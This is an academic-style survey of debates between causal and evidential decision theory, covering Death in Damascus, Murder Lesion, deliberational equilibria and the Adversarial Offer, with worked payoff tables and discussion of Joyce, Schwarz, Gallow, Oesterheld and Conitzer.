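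The coin is not ratifiable either. Suppose she has decided to buy it. Death may have foreseen this, but he cannot know where the coin will send her, so she has no reason to expect him in one city more than the other. Going straight to either city is then worth 5, and the coin is worth 5 − f. Harper's rule therefore excludes the coin along with both cities.

The opportunity defense from Newcomb's problem doesn't help the causalist much here. Buyers and refusers all face one city where Death is waiting, one where he is not, and the chance to buy, at the same price, a coin toss to choose between them. The buyers foreseeably do better even though their options are no better than the refusers'.

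### Selling her a ticket

The traveler may die because she refuses the coin, but nobody has taken money from her. The LessWrong wiki article *Death in Damascus* turns the original problem into a case of exploitation. As she chooses a city, a seller offers her a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. Under orthodox CDT, she should buy it. Whatever she believes about where Death is, at least one city seems to offer an even chance of survival or better, so the ticket combined with that city seems to be worth at least $5.50. Once she has chosen, she expects to die and thinks the ticket is worthless, so she sells it back for a cent. The seller has made 99 cents.

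She buys the ticket because of the same calculation that made her refuse the coin. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causalist chooses as if she had at least a 50% chance of survival, although she never believes that she can escape Death. Causalists can answer that her chance of surviving is different from the chance that a given city is safe, and that she needs the second to compare cities. That may be right about the choice of city, but the ticket pays only if she survives.

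Requiring ratifiability doesn't stop the sale. The agent has four options: each city, with or without a ticket. Whichever she settles on, the other city with a ticket then looks better, so the requirement rules out refusing the ticket as well as buying it. As the wiki article points out, a causalist who picks a city at random, with even odds, still buys the ticket. If Death can't foresee the outcome, the ticket is a good purchase, since half of buyers will collect $11. If he can, the seller never has to pay.

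### Doubts about Death's powers

*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018), an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, defends CDT against Ahmed. Lu accepts the proof that CDT never pays but denies that paying is rational.

Lu argues, among other things, that the traveler can randomize for free. A causalist who keeps changing her mind may end up evenly undecided, and something other than her reasons must then break the tie. Harper had already suggested that such a person's deliberation turns her into a chance device. If Death can't foresee how the tie will break, the traveler has no reason to pay for another way to randomize. She could also toss the penny she was going to pay the merchant. Lu's argument seems right if Death can't foresee any kind of chance event, but Ahmed's Death knows how she will break the tie.

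Lu doubts that anyone could have that power and considers two ways Death might get it. He might fit statistical models to her past behavior, but she has never been in this position before, so her past may be a poor guide. He might simulate her reasoning, but the simulation would end in the same indecision, without showing which city she will pick. Lu does not claim that these are the only ways, and there is an obvious third. Some process in her brain breaks the tie, and Death might know how it works even if she can't observe it.

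Lu also tries to explain away the feeling that the agent should pay for the merchant's coin. In Lu's first case, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties watches the kicker's tiny movements to see which way the ball will go. The kicker has a gadget that will randomize the direction of the kick at the last moment, but using it leaves a small scar. Everyone, including causalists, agrees that using it is sensible, because it causes the goalkeeper to guess badly. In the second case, when the kicker walks onto the pitch, the goalkeeper makes his prediction and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget now does nothing but leave a scar, and that people want to buy the coin because they confuse the second kind of case with the first.

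The second case is less helpful to CDT than Lu suggests. If the goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes shut, and cannot foresee what the gadget will do, then kickers who use it score half the time, while the others hardly ever score. Someone who thinks the traveler should buy the coin will think the kicker should use the gadget. Lu concedes that causalists will fare badly if Ahmed's case is a genuine decision problem and they cannot randomize for free, but says that rationality only requires making the best of one's situation. But everyone in this game faces the same situation, so it cannot explain why some players do worse than others.

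Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death*, which shares its title with Ahmed's paper, sorts the possibilities by what Death can foresee. The table gives the average payoffs if causalists remain undecided and evidentialists make a choice their theory permits.

| What Death can foresee | Causalist | Evidentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − f |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
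| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, although an evidentialist who could also remain undecided would do just as well. In the third row, which is Ahmed's case, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision. A traveler who is undecided between the cities, and knows that Death has foreseen the outcome, is certain to die, so going straight to either city looks better to her, and so does buying the coin. But if she is sure she will buy the coin, going straight to a city looks slightly better, and if she is sure she will go to one city, the other looks better, so CDT seems to permit none of her options.

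Schwarz finds some appeal in this. Suppose that the fee is the loss of both arms. A traveler who is about to pay it knows that she could go straight to Aleppo with the same even chance of survival and keep her arms. If we think she must pay anyway, that may be because we assume that some option has to be rational and see that going straight to either city is not. Still, he notes that some unstable states are better than others, and that deciding to buy the coin is the best of them when each is valued on the supposition that she is in it. Choosing on that basis would save her life half the time. As a general rule, it would also amount to EDT, since U(a | a) equals the evidential value V(a), and causalists would have to restrict it to problems where no option is stable.

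### When nothing is stable

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz shows that the difficulty arises even without a merchant, as long as Death can foresee how indecision ends. Remaining undecided then means certain death, while each city taken by itself seems to offer an even chance of survival, so the agent prefers either city to remaining undecided. Neither city is ratifiable, so no act or state of indecision is stable.

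He makes the case more vivid by supposing that Death foresees straight choices only 60% of the time but is never wrong about how indecision ends. A straight choice therefore gives her a 40% chance of survival, and indecision gives her none. That is a reason to pick a city and go, but whichever she picks, she will think that the other would have given her a 60% chance of survival.

Some theorists say that deliberation should end only in beliefs about what one will do, not in a special state that some further process must resolve. Schwarz objects because he wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and instructions that stop at beliefs don't specify what the agent does. He also objects that the problem returns if Death's sister is watching and will kill the traveler as soon as the traveler ends deliberation unsure of her own choice.

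He considers several responses without settling on one. Perhaps every option is forbidden and the traveler is in a rational dilemma. Perhaps the theory is silent, so that no option is either forbidden or permitted, or it is indeterminate which options are permitted. Or there might be a backup rule for choosing among unstable options. The first three are unattractive to someone worried about exploitation, because a traveler who gets no advice about the cities gets none about the ticket either. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, likewise calls the right causalist response to such instability an open problem.

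### Dionysos in Damascus

Choosing a stable option can be worse than having none to choose. In another of Schwarz's examples, the traveler can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably foreseen where she will end up, even if she ends up there through indecision. If he expects her in Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet her in that city for a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he expects her in Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god is waiting in Homs to torture her, whatever Dionysos expects.

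| | He expects Aleppo | He expects Damascus | He expects Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| She goes to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

As before, deciding on either Aleppo or Damascus gives her reason to prefer the other, and no state of indecision between them is stable. Homs is ratifiable because, if she decides to go there, she can be confident that the gas is ready in the other cities, and torture at −20 is better than death at −25. So if she must choose a ratifiable act, she has to go to Homs and be tortured, even though she could have put up with an orgy instead.

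Schwarz can imagine a causalist accepting this in the spirit of two-boxing. The causalist wishes that Dionysos had thought her irrational, but he didn't, and given what he has prepared, Homs is the best place left. Schwarz also considers treating "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single coarse option. Supposing that she will go to one of the two, each is worth −0.5 on average and Homs is worth −10, so the coarse option is ratifiable. She could then discard Homs and pick either of the others. Schwarz vaguely recalls that Jordan Howard Sobel, another early causal decision theorist, proposed something similar.

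In the comments on Schwarz's post, Gallow objects to counting indecision as an option. If it is an option, and it leads to death wherever Death is waiting, a standard fixed-point theorem still guarantees an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the traveler thinks she is equally likely to choose either city and gives no probability to choosing indecision. The theory would then both require her to end up undecided between the cities and forbid it. Gallow takes this contradiction to show that causalists who want deliberation to end in equilibrium should not treat indecision as something she can choose.

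Gallow would not always rule out Homs, either. On his theory, she should choose the act that would give her the best news about how much good it does compared with the alternatives. If she goes to Aleppo or Damascus, she will think she has done 9 units better than she would have in Homs. If she goes to Homs, she will think she has done 5 units better than she would have in the other cities. So she should go to Aleppo or Damascus. But if the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, she would think that going to Homs had done 10 units better, so she should go there.

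Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but thinks it might still be the right solution to some problems. A theory that allows this has to take into account the disadvantages of indecision, including that of facing someone who can foresee how it will end. Schwarz says that if Death can foresee this, the theory can't recommend being undecided between the two cities.

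## Murder Lesion: deliberating until beliefs settle

In Death in Damascus neither city looks like the right answer, so critics can't easily accuse CDT of recommending the wrong one. In 2007 Andy Egan published cases in which one option seems clearly right and argued that CDT recommends the other. Some causalists reply that he applied the theory too early, to beliefs that the agent would revise while deliberating.

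### Egan's objection

In Egan's Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is a trained shot and thinks she would probably hit him, and she would be much better off if she did. If she shoots and misses, he will find out and things will go badly for her. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand when shooting. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss. Nothing Mary does now affects whether she has it.

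James Joyce put numbers on the case in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012).

| | She has the lesion | She does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| She shoots | −30 | 10 |
| She refrains | 0 | 0 |

Mary is initially 20% confident that she has the lesion and 24% confident that she will shoot. Two-thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, compared with one in nineteen of those who refrain. On her initial beliefs, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and refraining is worth 0, so CDT seems to favor shooting. An evidentialist instead uses the two-thirds figure, values shooting at about −16.7, and refrains.

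Egan thought it obvious that Mary should not shoot, and the people he asked agreed. He objected that in such cases CDT endorses an act that the agent confidently expects to turn out worse than the alternative.

Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to the case against CDT, and that anyone who still accepts the theory after Newcomb's problem can accept it after these. But the examples differ from Newcomb's problem on the charge of exploitability, because a two-boxer loses nothing, while the typical shooter ends up worse off than if she had not fired.

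Egan's other example has the same structure. Pressing a button will kill all psychopaths, and the agent would like that unless she is one herself. She is confident that she isn't, but she also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Schwarz finds these beliefs odd in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. If pressing were the rational choice, and she knew that she was rational, she would know that she was about to press, so she could not be confident that she wasn't a psychopath. So if CDT recommends pressing, an agent who follows it can be in Egan's situation only if she doubts her own rationality. The same goes for Mary, who is supposed to be fairly sure that she won't do what CDT recommends.

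Bales answers Egan by treating an agent's options as intentions, not bodily acts. Mary must then choose whether to intend to shoot, and she can learn something about the lesion from her intention before she pulls the trigger. That alone doesn't settle what she should intend, because an intention to refrain would be evidence that her aim is good.

### Which beliefs to act on

Joyce's answer combines two principles. Under Current Evaluation, an agent should rank her acts by their causal expected utility, calculated from her current beliefs. Under Full Information, she should act on that ranking only if her beliefs reflect all the relevant evidence freely available to her.

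Blackjack shows how the two fit together. A player deciding whether to take another card should judge by the odds as she now sees them. But if she hasn't looked at some of the cards already dealt face up, she shouldn't play yet. Her estimate may be reasonable given what she knows, but a glance at the table would give her a better one.

Mary's free evidence is her own inclination to shoot. When she calculates that shooting is worth 2, she has reason to think she is more likely to shoot than she had supposed, and so more likely to have the lesion. Joyce can therefore agree with Egan that shooting is worth 2 given Mary's initial beliefs, but deny that this makes shooting permissible, because she should not act on those beliefs.

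### Running the deliberation

Skyrms described how such an agent might continue in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). His procedure amounts to a loop:

1. The agent calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her current beliefs.
2. She averages these values, weighting each by her probability of doing the act. Skyrms calls this average the status quo, and it is what she currently expects to get from the problem.
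3. She raises her probability of doing the acts that are better than the status quo and lowers the probability of the others.
4. She uses the new probabilities of her acts to update her beliefs about the world.
5. She goes back to the first step, and stops when her probabilities no longer change.

Many rules would work for the third step. A simple one that gives Joyce's figures is to add 30 to every value, so that none is negative, and then multiply each act's probability by its value divided by the value of the status quo. Shooting then starts at 32, refraining at 30, and the status quo at 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48. Mary's probability of shooting rises from 0.24 to 0.24 × 32 / 30.48, or about 0.252.

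For the fourth step, she holds fixed the probability of the lesion given each act. Her new confidence that she has it is 0.252 × 2/3 + 0.748 × 1/19, or about 0.207. That makes shooting worth only 1.71, so her next adjustment is smaller.

| Round | Probability of shooting | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.71 |
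| 2 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.219 | 1.22 |
| Limit | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

In the limit she is 25% confident that she has the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as refraining, so she has no reason to become more inclined toward either. She would reach the same point if she began by expecting to shoot. If she thought she was 60% likely to shoot, for example, her confidence in the lesion would be about 42% and shooting would be worth about −6.8, so she would move back toward refraining.

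Armendt notes that an agent who adjusts her beliefs in separate steps may swing back and forth, although she will still settle if the swings become small enough. With more than two options, she may have no stable point to reach.

### What she may do at the end

Joyce holds that the two acts are tied once Mary's beliefs have settled, so she may pick either. He thinks CDT permitted either act all along, even while her provisional calculations favored shooting.

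Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, treats foreseeable regret about a decision as a sign of irrationality. If Mary decides outright to shoot, she will expect to have the lesion and wish she had refrained, and if she decides outright to refrain, she will expect to have good aim and wish she had shot. Arntzenius therefore requires her to be in equilibrium when she decides. He regards the step-by-step process as only a way to help us see that an equilibrium exists, since an ideally rational person would have had the right beliefs from the start. On his account, if Mary acts with a 32% credence that she will shoot, she performs a mixed act that gives shooting a 32% chance. Plommer, who argued against the usual way of valuing mixed acts, tentatively defends Joyce's version instead.

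Armendt thinks that both men have added something to CDT that it doesn't need. On his own version, which he calls unadorned, the theory evaluates Mary's acts at every moment of her deliberation, and if she acts, she should do whatever is best given her beliefs at that moment. He replies to Egan that CDT stops recommending shooting as soon as Mary comes to expect that she would miss, so Egan is criticizing the theory for a recommendation based on her earlier beliefs. Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from taking one step of the deliberation and stopping there. If Mary took one more step, she would see her reluctance to shoot as a sign of good aim.

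Armendt also points out that Full Information doesn't apply when further thought has drawbacks, since Mary may get tired or run out of time. His rule of thumb for these problems is to recognize where the deliberation is heading and just pick an option. If Mary sees that she would end in a tie, she doesn't need to work out the exact probabilities at which it occurs.

This makes Armendt's version more realistic than Joyce's, but also easier to exploit. Someone who could set Mary's deadline could ask for her answer while she still valued shooting at 2, and on Armendt's view she would be right to shoot. Joyce can say that an agent with time to think would not be exploited this way. Whether the time helps depends on what happens to people who reach the tie and then shoot.

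Armendt's view also bears on a disagreement about which theory critics of CDT are arguing against. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow uses "orthodox" for the rule of maximizing causal expected utility on current beliefs, and lists Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce separately as deliberational causalists. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz puts "orthodox CDT" in quotation marks and takes Oesterheld and Conitzer to mean by it a theory that evaluates options by the agent's beliefs before she deliberates. He prefers a version in which the option she chooses must be best at the time of choice, and he thinks any sensible version would leave the agent in Egan's button case undecided.

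If the theory Schwarz describes allows an agent to act on beliefs she has already given up, it would be hard to find anyone who defends it. Armendt explicitly rejects acting on such beliefs. But he does defend orthodox CDT in Gallow's sense, since he lets an agent act before her beliefs have settled. An argument against acting on unsettled beliefs therefore applies to Armendt's view, though it may not apply to Joyce's or Arntzenius's.

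### Can she be undecided and still in control?

In Schwarz's version of the button case, the agent gets −90 if she presses and is a psychopath, 10 if she presses and isn't, and 0 if she does nothing. In equilibrium, she is 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press. She is then 10% confident that she is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected payoff of 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0.

Ahmed objects to this in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. If she is indifferent between pressing and not pressing, he asks, how can she be so confident that she won't press? She seems to be predicting her own behavior as a spectator would, and to have given up her agency.

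Schwarz compares the agent in the button case with a donkey between two equally attractive stacks of hay. The donkey can resolve to eat from one stack and be confident that it will, even though it still likes both equally. The comparison is imperfect, because the agent can't resolve to press without making pressing look worse. Schwarz also suggests that indecision involves a reduced form of agency, in which she controls how strongly she leans each way but not which act results. That is plausible, but as in Death in Damascus, a predictor might understand what breaks the tie better than she does.

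Ahmed also argues that a causalist is committed to pressing, whatever she says about equilibrium. His argument adds a second button, B, to the original button, A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is no evidence that the agent is a psychopath. Everyone can agree that pressing B is better than doing nothing. If she must choose between the buttons, the psychopaths die either way, so causal dominance favors A, which is free. Since pressing A is better than pressing B, and pressing B is better than doing nothing, Ahmed concludes that pressing A must be better than doing nothing.

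Ahmed's argument depends on each button keeping its value from one problem to the next. Schwarz replies that the values change because the agent's beliefs about herself change. In the choice between A and B, a causalist expects to press A, so she becomes confident that she is a psychopath, and A is worth about −90 to her. In the choice between A and doing nothing, she ends up undecided, and A is worth 0. If all three options are available, Schwarz says she should lean 90% toward doing nothing and 10% toward A. Once her beliefs settle, she never prefers pressing A to doing nothing, so Ahmed's chain of comparisons fails.

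### What happens to the people who shoot

Joyce permits Mary to shoot once her beliefs have settled. Suppose many people like her deliberate as he recommends, and the correlation between shooting and the lesion persists among them. Two-thirds of those who pick shooting have the lesion, so on average they get 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7. Those who refrain get 0, so if 32% of the group shoot, the whole group averages about −5.4.

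The people who refrain also have something to regret, because only one in nineteen of them has the lesion and shooting would have gained them about 7.9 on average. This is why a causalist doesn't simply tell Mary to refrain. But missing a gain of 7.9 is not as bad as losing 16.7, and only the shooters lose anything. By the definition of exploitation used for sellers and buyers, the shooters accepted an expected loss when they could have refrained and lost nothing.

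The opportunity defense doesn't help them either, because most of the shooters would have been better off if they had refrained. This claim compares causal effects and requires no assumptions specific to EDT.

Joyce replies that regret over the choice may be unwarranted. Mary has already taken account of what her leanings tell her about the lesion, and the two acts are tied. If something unrelated to the lesion breaks the tie, her shooting gives her no further evidence about whether she has it. A quarter of the people who shoot in this way will have the lesion, and the average payoff for the whole group will be 0. Someone who shoots in this way and concludes that she probably has the lesion would be relying on a correlation that holds among other shooters but not among people who picked at random.

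The reply works for some versions of the story. It is less convincing if the lesion itself affects which way a tie breaks, as it may, since Egan's lesion is supposed to cause murder attempts. Joyce's calculation also has a problem. Mary reached equilibrium by assuming throughout that two-thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, and that one in nineteen of those who refrain do. She should expect to regret shooting if she still believes this when she picks, and otherwise she needs a reason to drop the assumption just as her deliberation ends.

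Gallow's version of CDT, which he calls a "heterodox revision," avoids the problem. It recommends the act that would be the best news about how much good it does compared with the alternatives. If Mary shoots, she should think she has done 16.7 units worse than if she had refrained. If she refrains, she should think she has done 7.9 units worse than if she had shot. Refraining is the better news, so the theory recommends it. The theory still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and its verdicts don't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act.

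### Evidence from one's own leanings

Joyce's reply would be stronger if there were a general reason for the correlation to disappear by the end of deliberation. Ellery Eells proposed one in the 1980s to show that evidentialists could take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

If an agent felt a tickle in her little finger only when the predictor had put the million in the box, and always then, checking for the tickle would settle whether the money was there. Her choice would give her no further evidence about it, so an evidentialist would take both boxes. Eells argued that whatever the predictor detects can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, he thought, that knowledge has the same effect as the tickle, and he called it a metatickle. Jeffrey had a similar idea that did not require a common cause of the prediction and the choice.

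Skyrms tested the proposal by applying his procedure to an evidentialist. He assumed that the correlation between her choice and the million shrinks toward zero as she becomes certain of either choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why this doesn't always lead her to take both boxes. While she is undecided, the correlation is strong, so she leans toward taking one box. As she becomes surer that she will take one, the correlation weakens. With the usual payoffs, the two choices are equally good when the million is only 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. At that point her leaning stops changing, and she remains almost sure she will take one box.

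Huttegger thinks she has no reason to stop there. The two choices may be tied, but they are still correlated with the money, so she may have more to learn by thinking about her own attitudes. In his model, the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing keep moving toward each other, whatever she currently prefers. Once the gap falls below 0.1 percentage points, she starts to favor two-boxing, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes, as a causalist would.

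Lewis objected to Eells that decision theory should also guide people who don't know their own minds. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories. His result requires that the agent's choice depend only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts, and that she can find out everything relevant about these by reflection. He grants that the result can fail if she thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions.

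Even with full self-knowledge, agreement in Newcomb's problem doesn't extend to problems like Mary's. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) applies Huttegger's model to a version in which fleeing to Aleppo costs 1 unit, so the traveler gets 0 or 10 in Damascus and −1 or 9 in Aleppo. An evidentialist is indifferent between the cities when two probabilities add up to 0.9: the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and the probability that he is there given that she flees. Khan assumes that the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed. Their sum therefore doesn't change, so she stays in Damascus if it starts above 0.9 and flees if it starts below.

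In Newcomb's problem the preference depends on the difference between two probabilities, which shrinks as they approach each other, so Huttegger's agent always ends up with the same preference. Khan finds that an evidential traveler ends in the same mixed state as Joyce's causalist only if her deliberation follows a very specific path and speed.

Khan lists Murder Lesion among the problems with a similar structure, and Joyce's figures show how much Mary's choice depends on the way her beliefs change as she deliberates. An evidential Mary prefers to refrain as long as the probability of the lesion given that she shoots is above 25%. That probability starts at two-thirds, and the probability of the lesion given that she refrains starts at one in nineteen. If the two approach each other at the same speed, they meet at about 36%, and she refrains. If they meet at 20%, her initial overall confidence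 that she has the lesion, she shoots.

The two theories agree once Mary considers the lesion equally likely whether she shoots or refrains, because her choice then gives her no evidence about the lesion and both formulas assign shooting the same value. But then her leanings no longer affect her beliefs, so the instability is gone too. She should shoot if the lesion is less than 25% likely and refrain if it is more likely. Joyce's equilibrium, in which she may do either, exists only because he keeps the two conditional probabilities different. A causalist who says the correlation vanishes when Mary chooses has to explain why it was still there while she was deliberating.

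If a predictor knows something about how an agent chooses that she can't discover by reflection, her act will still be evidence about his prediction however long she deliberates. Huttegger remarks that such an agent must believe that someone with this knowledge could exploit her, and that a causalist may be in the same uncomfortable position as an evidentialist.

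## The Adversarial Offer: an expected loss from a single purchase

Oesterheld and Conitzer devised a case, the Adversarial Offer, in which someone profits from a single unstable choice by a causalist. In Mary's case, by contrast, nobody profits when she shoots and misses.

### The offer

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. Both believe he had a 75% chance of being right. She knows the rules and has no coin or other chance device whose outcome he could not foresee. The table shows her gain or loss.

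| | He expected box 1 | He expected box 2 | He expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| She buys box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| She buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her current confidence that he expected her to buy box 1, box 2 and nothing. Box 1 has money in it unless he expected her to buy it, so she thinks it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. The three numbers add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be one half or more. The causal expected utility of buying that box is at least

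½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and declining is worth nothing. Orthodox CDT therefore recommends buying a box, whatever she believes about the prediction.

But the box she buys is full only if the seller was wrong, which happens 25% of the time, so it holds 75 cents on average and he makes an average of 25 cents per sale. If a thousand causalists accept the offer, they pay $1,000 and get back about $750. Once she has paid, each of them also expects to lose money, because her purchase is evidence of what he predicted. An evidentialist takes that evidence into account beforehand and buys nothing.

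The case closely resembles Death in Damascus, but the traveler in that case had to end up in one of the two cities. The buyer can keep her dollar and go home, so her expected loss counts as exploitation.

The reply that the purchase was good by her own calculation fails if the seller's predictions are never wrong, because the box she buys is then always empty and she loses $1 for certain. One might object that this isn't a proper Dutch book, because a bookmaker should not know more than his customer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outsider could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller could then sell them without looking inside.

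### How little the seller needs to know

The seller can profit by predicting only slightly better than chance, even if a causalist doubts that anyone could predict her very accurately. If he knows that she follows orthodox CDT, he knows that she will buy one of the boxes, so he could be right half the time by guessing. Suppose he does a little better and is right with probability a, and he puts F dollars in the box he expects her to leave. At least one box is then worth F/2 − 1 or more to her, so she buys if F is above $2. He pays out F only when he is wrong, so he profits on average if (1 − a) × F is less than $1.

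Whenever a is above one half, some amounts meet both conditions. At 55% accuracy, these are the amounts between $2 and about $2.22. If the seller chooses $2.10, the buyer expects at least one box to be worth at least 5 cents more than its $1 price. The seller pays out 0.45 × $2.10 = 94.5 cents on average, and so keeps 5.5 cents of every dollar. The buyer would be safe from every such seller only if none could predict her choice better than chance.

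People are rarely that unpredictable, even when they have good reason to be. Rock-paper-scissors has a similar structure, and Oesterheld and Conitzer cite evidence that most players follow patterns an opponent can exploit. One online program predicts a person's next move from their earlier moves and data from other players. By October 2020, after some 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won about 62% of those that were not draws. This evidence comes from repeated play, whereas a seller who makes one offer to a stranger has no earlier moves to learn from. He would have to rely on what similar buyers had done, but he needs an edge of only a few percentage points.

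A defender might reply that a predictable buyer is not really following CDT, because the theory requires her to outthink the seller or to act randomly enough to defeat him. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a buyer that is a deterministic computer program and a seller who has its source code. The seller can predict the program's choice perfectly, however it reaches its decision. The defender's view implies that no such program could follow CDT, a conclusion Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. It would also make the rationality of a purchase depend on how much the seller knows about the buyer.

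Other causalists may grant that the offer is possible but say that CDT was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone has tested a car under water. They admit that they have little to say against it, but they expect few decision theorists to like it, because the offer is so similar to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor also puts money in boxes before the agent chooses. If CDT isn't meant for such cases, causalists can't count its verdict in Newcomb's problem in its favor, and many of them became causalists because of that verdict. We would also still want a theory for agents whom others can predict.

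### Ratifying, deliberating and staying undecided

Requiring ratifiability doesn't help the buyer. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, he is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. The table gives each act's causal expected utility in dollars, assuming the buyer has decided on the act at the head of the column.

| | Supposing she buys box 1 | Supposing she buys box 2 | Supposing she buys nothing |
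|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Box 2 | 1.625 | −0.25 | 1.625 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she decides to buy one box, she thinks it is probably empty and would rather buy the other. If she decides to buy nothing, she thinks both boxes are probably full and would rather buy either one. No act is ratifiable, so Harper's rule excludes declining as well as both purchases and leaves her without advice.

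Joyce's deliberator does get advice. She can't settle while she still gives declining some weight, because at least one box always looks 50 cents better than declining. She can't settle on one box either, because the other would then look better. She therefore ends up equally inclined toward the two boxes. On the figures above, each is then worth (−0.25 + 1.625) / 2, or about 69 cents, so she may pick either and expects to make money.

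How much the buyer actually gains or loses depends on how she breaks the tie. If the seller knows nothing about what breaks it, the box she takes will be full at least half the time, and she gains 50 cents or more on average. If he foresees her pick 75% of the time, she loses 25 cents on average. In Murder Lesion, Joyce could suppose that something unrelated to the lesion breaks the tie. A similar assumption is harder to make here, because the seller makes money by finding out what breaks the tie. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention agents who settle ties by alphabetical order. If such a buyer knows her own habit, she should expect to buy box 1, which makes box 2 look better and removes the tie. If she doesn't know it and the seller does, he can leave box 1 empty every time.

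Schwarz thinks that the buyer should remain undecided, provided that the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end. She then profits on average, and does better than an evidentialist who buys nothing. If the seller can foresee how it will end, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz still finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, and sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. He could understand someone who held that the norms of rationality don't settle what to do here.

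Schwarz is surely right that the agent should keep her dollar, but it is hard to find anything in CDT that supports this. On the supposition that she declines, each box is worth $1.625 to her. Declining is best if she evaluates each act on the supposition that she performs it, but that is the formula of evidential decision theory. And if CDT doesn't settle what she should do, a buyer who loses her money hasn't violated it.

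### Comparing how much each act improves things

Some recent theories use the beliefs an agent would have on the supposition of each act, as EDT does, but still recommend two-boxing. They might seem well placed to avoid the loss. In Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the agent compares acts in pairs using this quantity:

N(a, b) = [U(a | a) − U(b | a)] − [U(b | b) − U(a | b)]

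The first bracket is how much more good she would expect a to do than b if she chose a. The second is how much more good she would expect b to do than a if she chose b. She has reason to prefer a to b if N(a, b) is positive. When there are more than two acts, these preferences may run in a circle, so she starts with the strongest and works down, dropping any preference that would complete a circle with stronger ones.

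In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski (2022) treats the same comparison as a match between two options. He considers several rules for picking winners from the results. He illustrates with a rule on which an option is permissible if it belongs to the smallest set whose members defeat every option outside it. David Barnett also compares acts in pairs this way. According to Gallow, Barnett would let the agent's preferences form a cycle when the comparisons do.

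The following calculation is this report's own application of these rules to the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller predicts perfectly. If the buyer takes box 1, she loses $1 and would have done $1 better by declining. If she declines, both boxes are full, and she would have done $2 better by buying one. So N(box 1, nothing) = (−1 − 0) − (0 − 2) = 1, which favors buying. The result for box 2 is the same, and the two boxes tie. Because these comparisons don't form a circle, all three theories favor buying a box, although the buyer is certain to lose $1. If the seller is 75% accurate, the comparison favors buying by 1.375.

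Gallow discusses a similar case in which his rule gives a more attractive answer. A predictor called the Frustrator offers three boxes for free. If she expects the agent to take A, she leaves $100 in B and nothing in A. If she expects the agent to take B, she does the reverse. Box C always holds $40, and if she expects the agent to take C, she also leaves $40 in A and B. Her predictions are 80% reliable. Under orthodox CDT, at least one of A and B is always better than C. On Gallow's rule, C is best, because someone who takes C expects that A or B would have been only $2 better, while someone who takes A or B expects that C would have been $26 better.

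The safe option does well against the Frustrator because an agent who takes it has little to regret. But the seller in the Adversarial Offer fills both boxes when he expects a refusal, so refusing looks like a missed opportunity. If he predicts perfectly and the buyer follows one of these theories, he never has to fill both.

A buyer could instead compare each act with the best alternative and choose the act that falls least short. Podgorski mentions this as one version of a benchmark theory, which measures each act against a standard set by how the options do, supposing that act is chosen. With a perfect predictor, buying box 1 falls $3 short, because she loses $1 when box 2 would have gained her $2. Declining falls only $2 short, so she declines.

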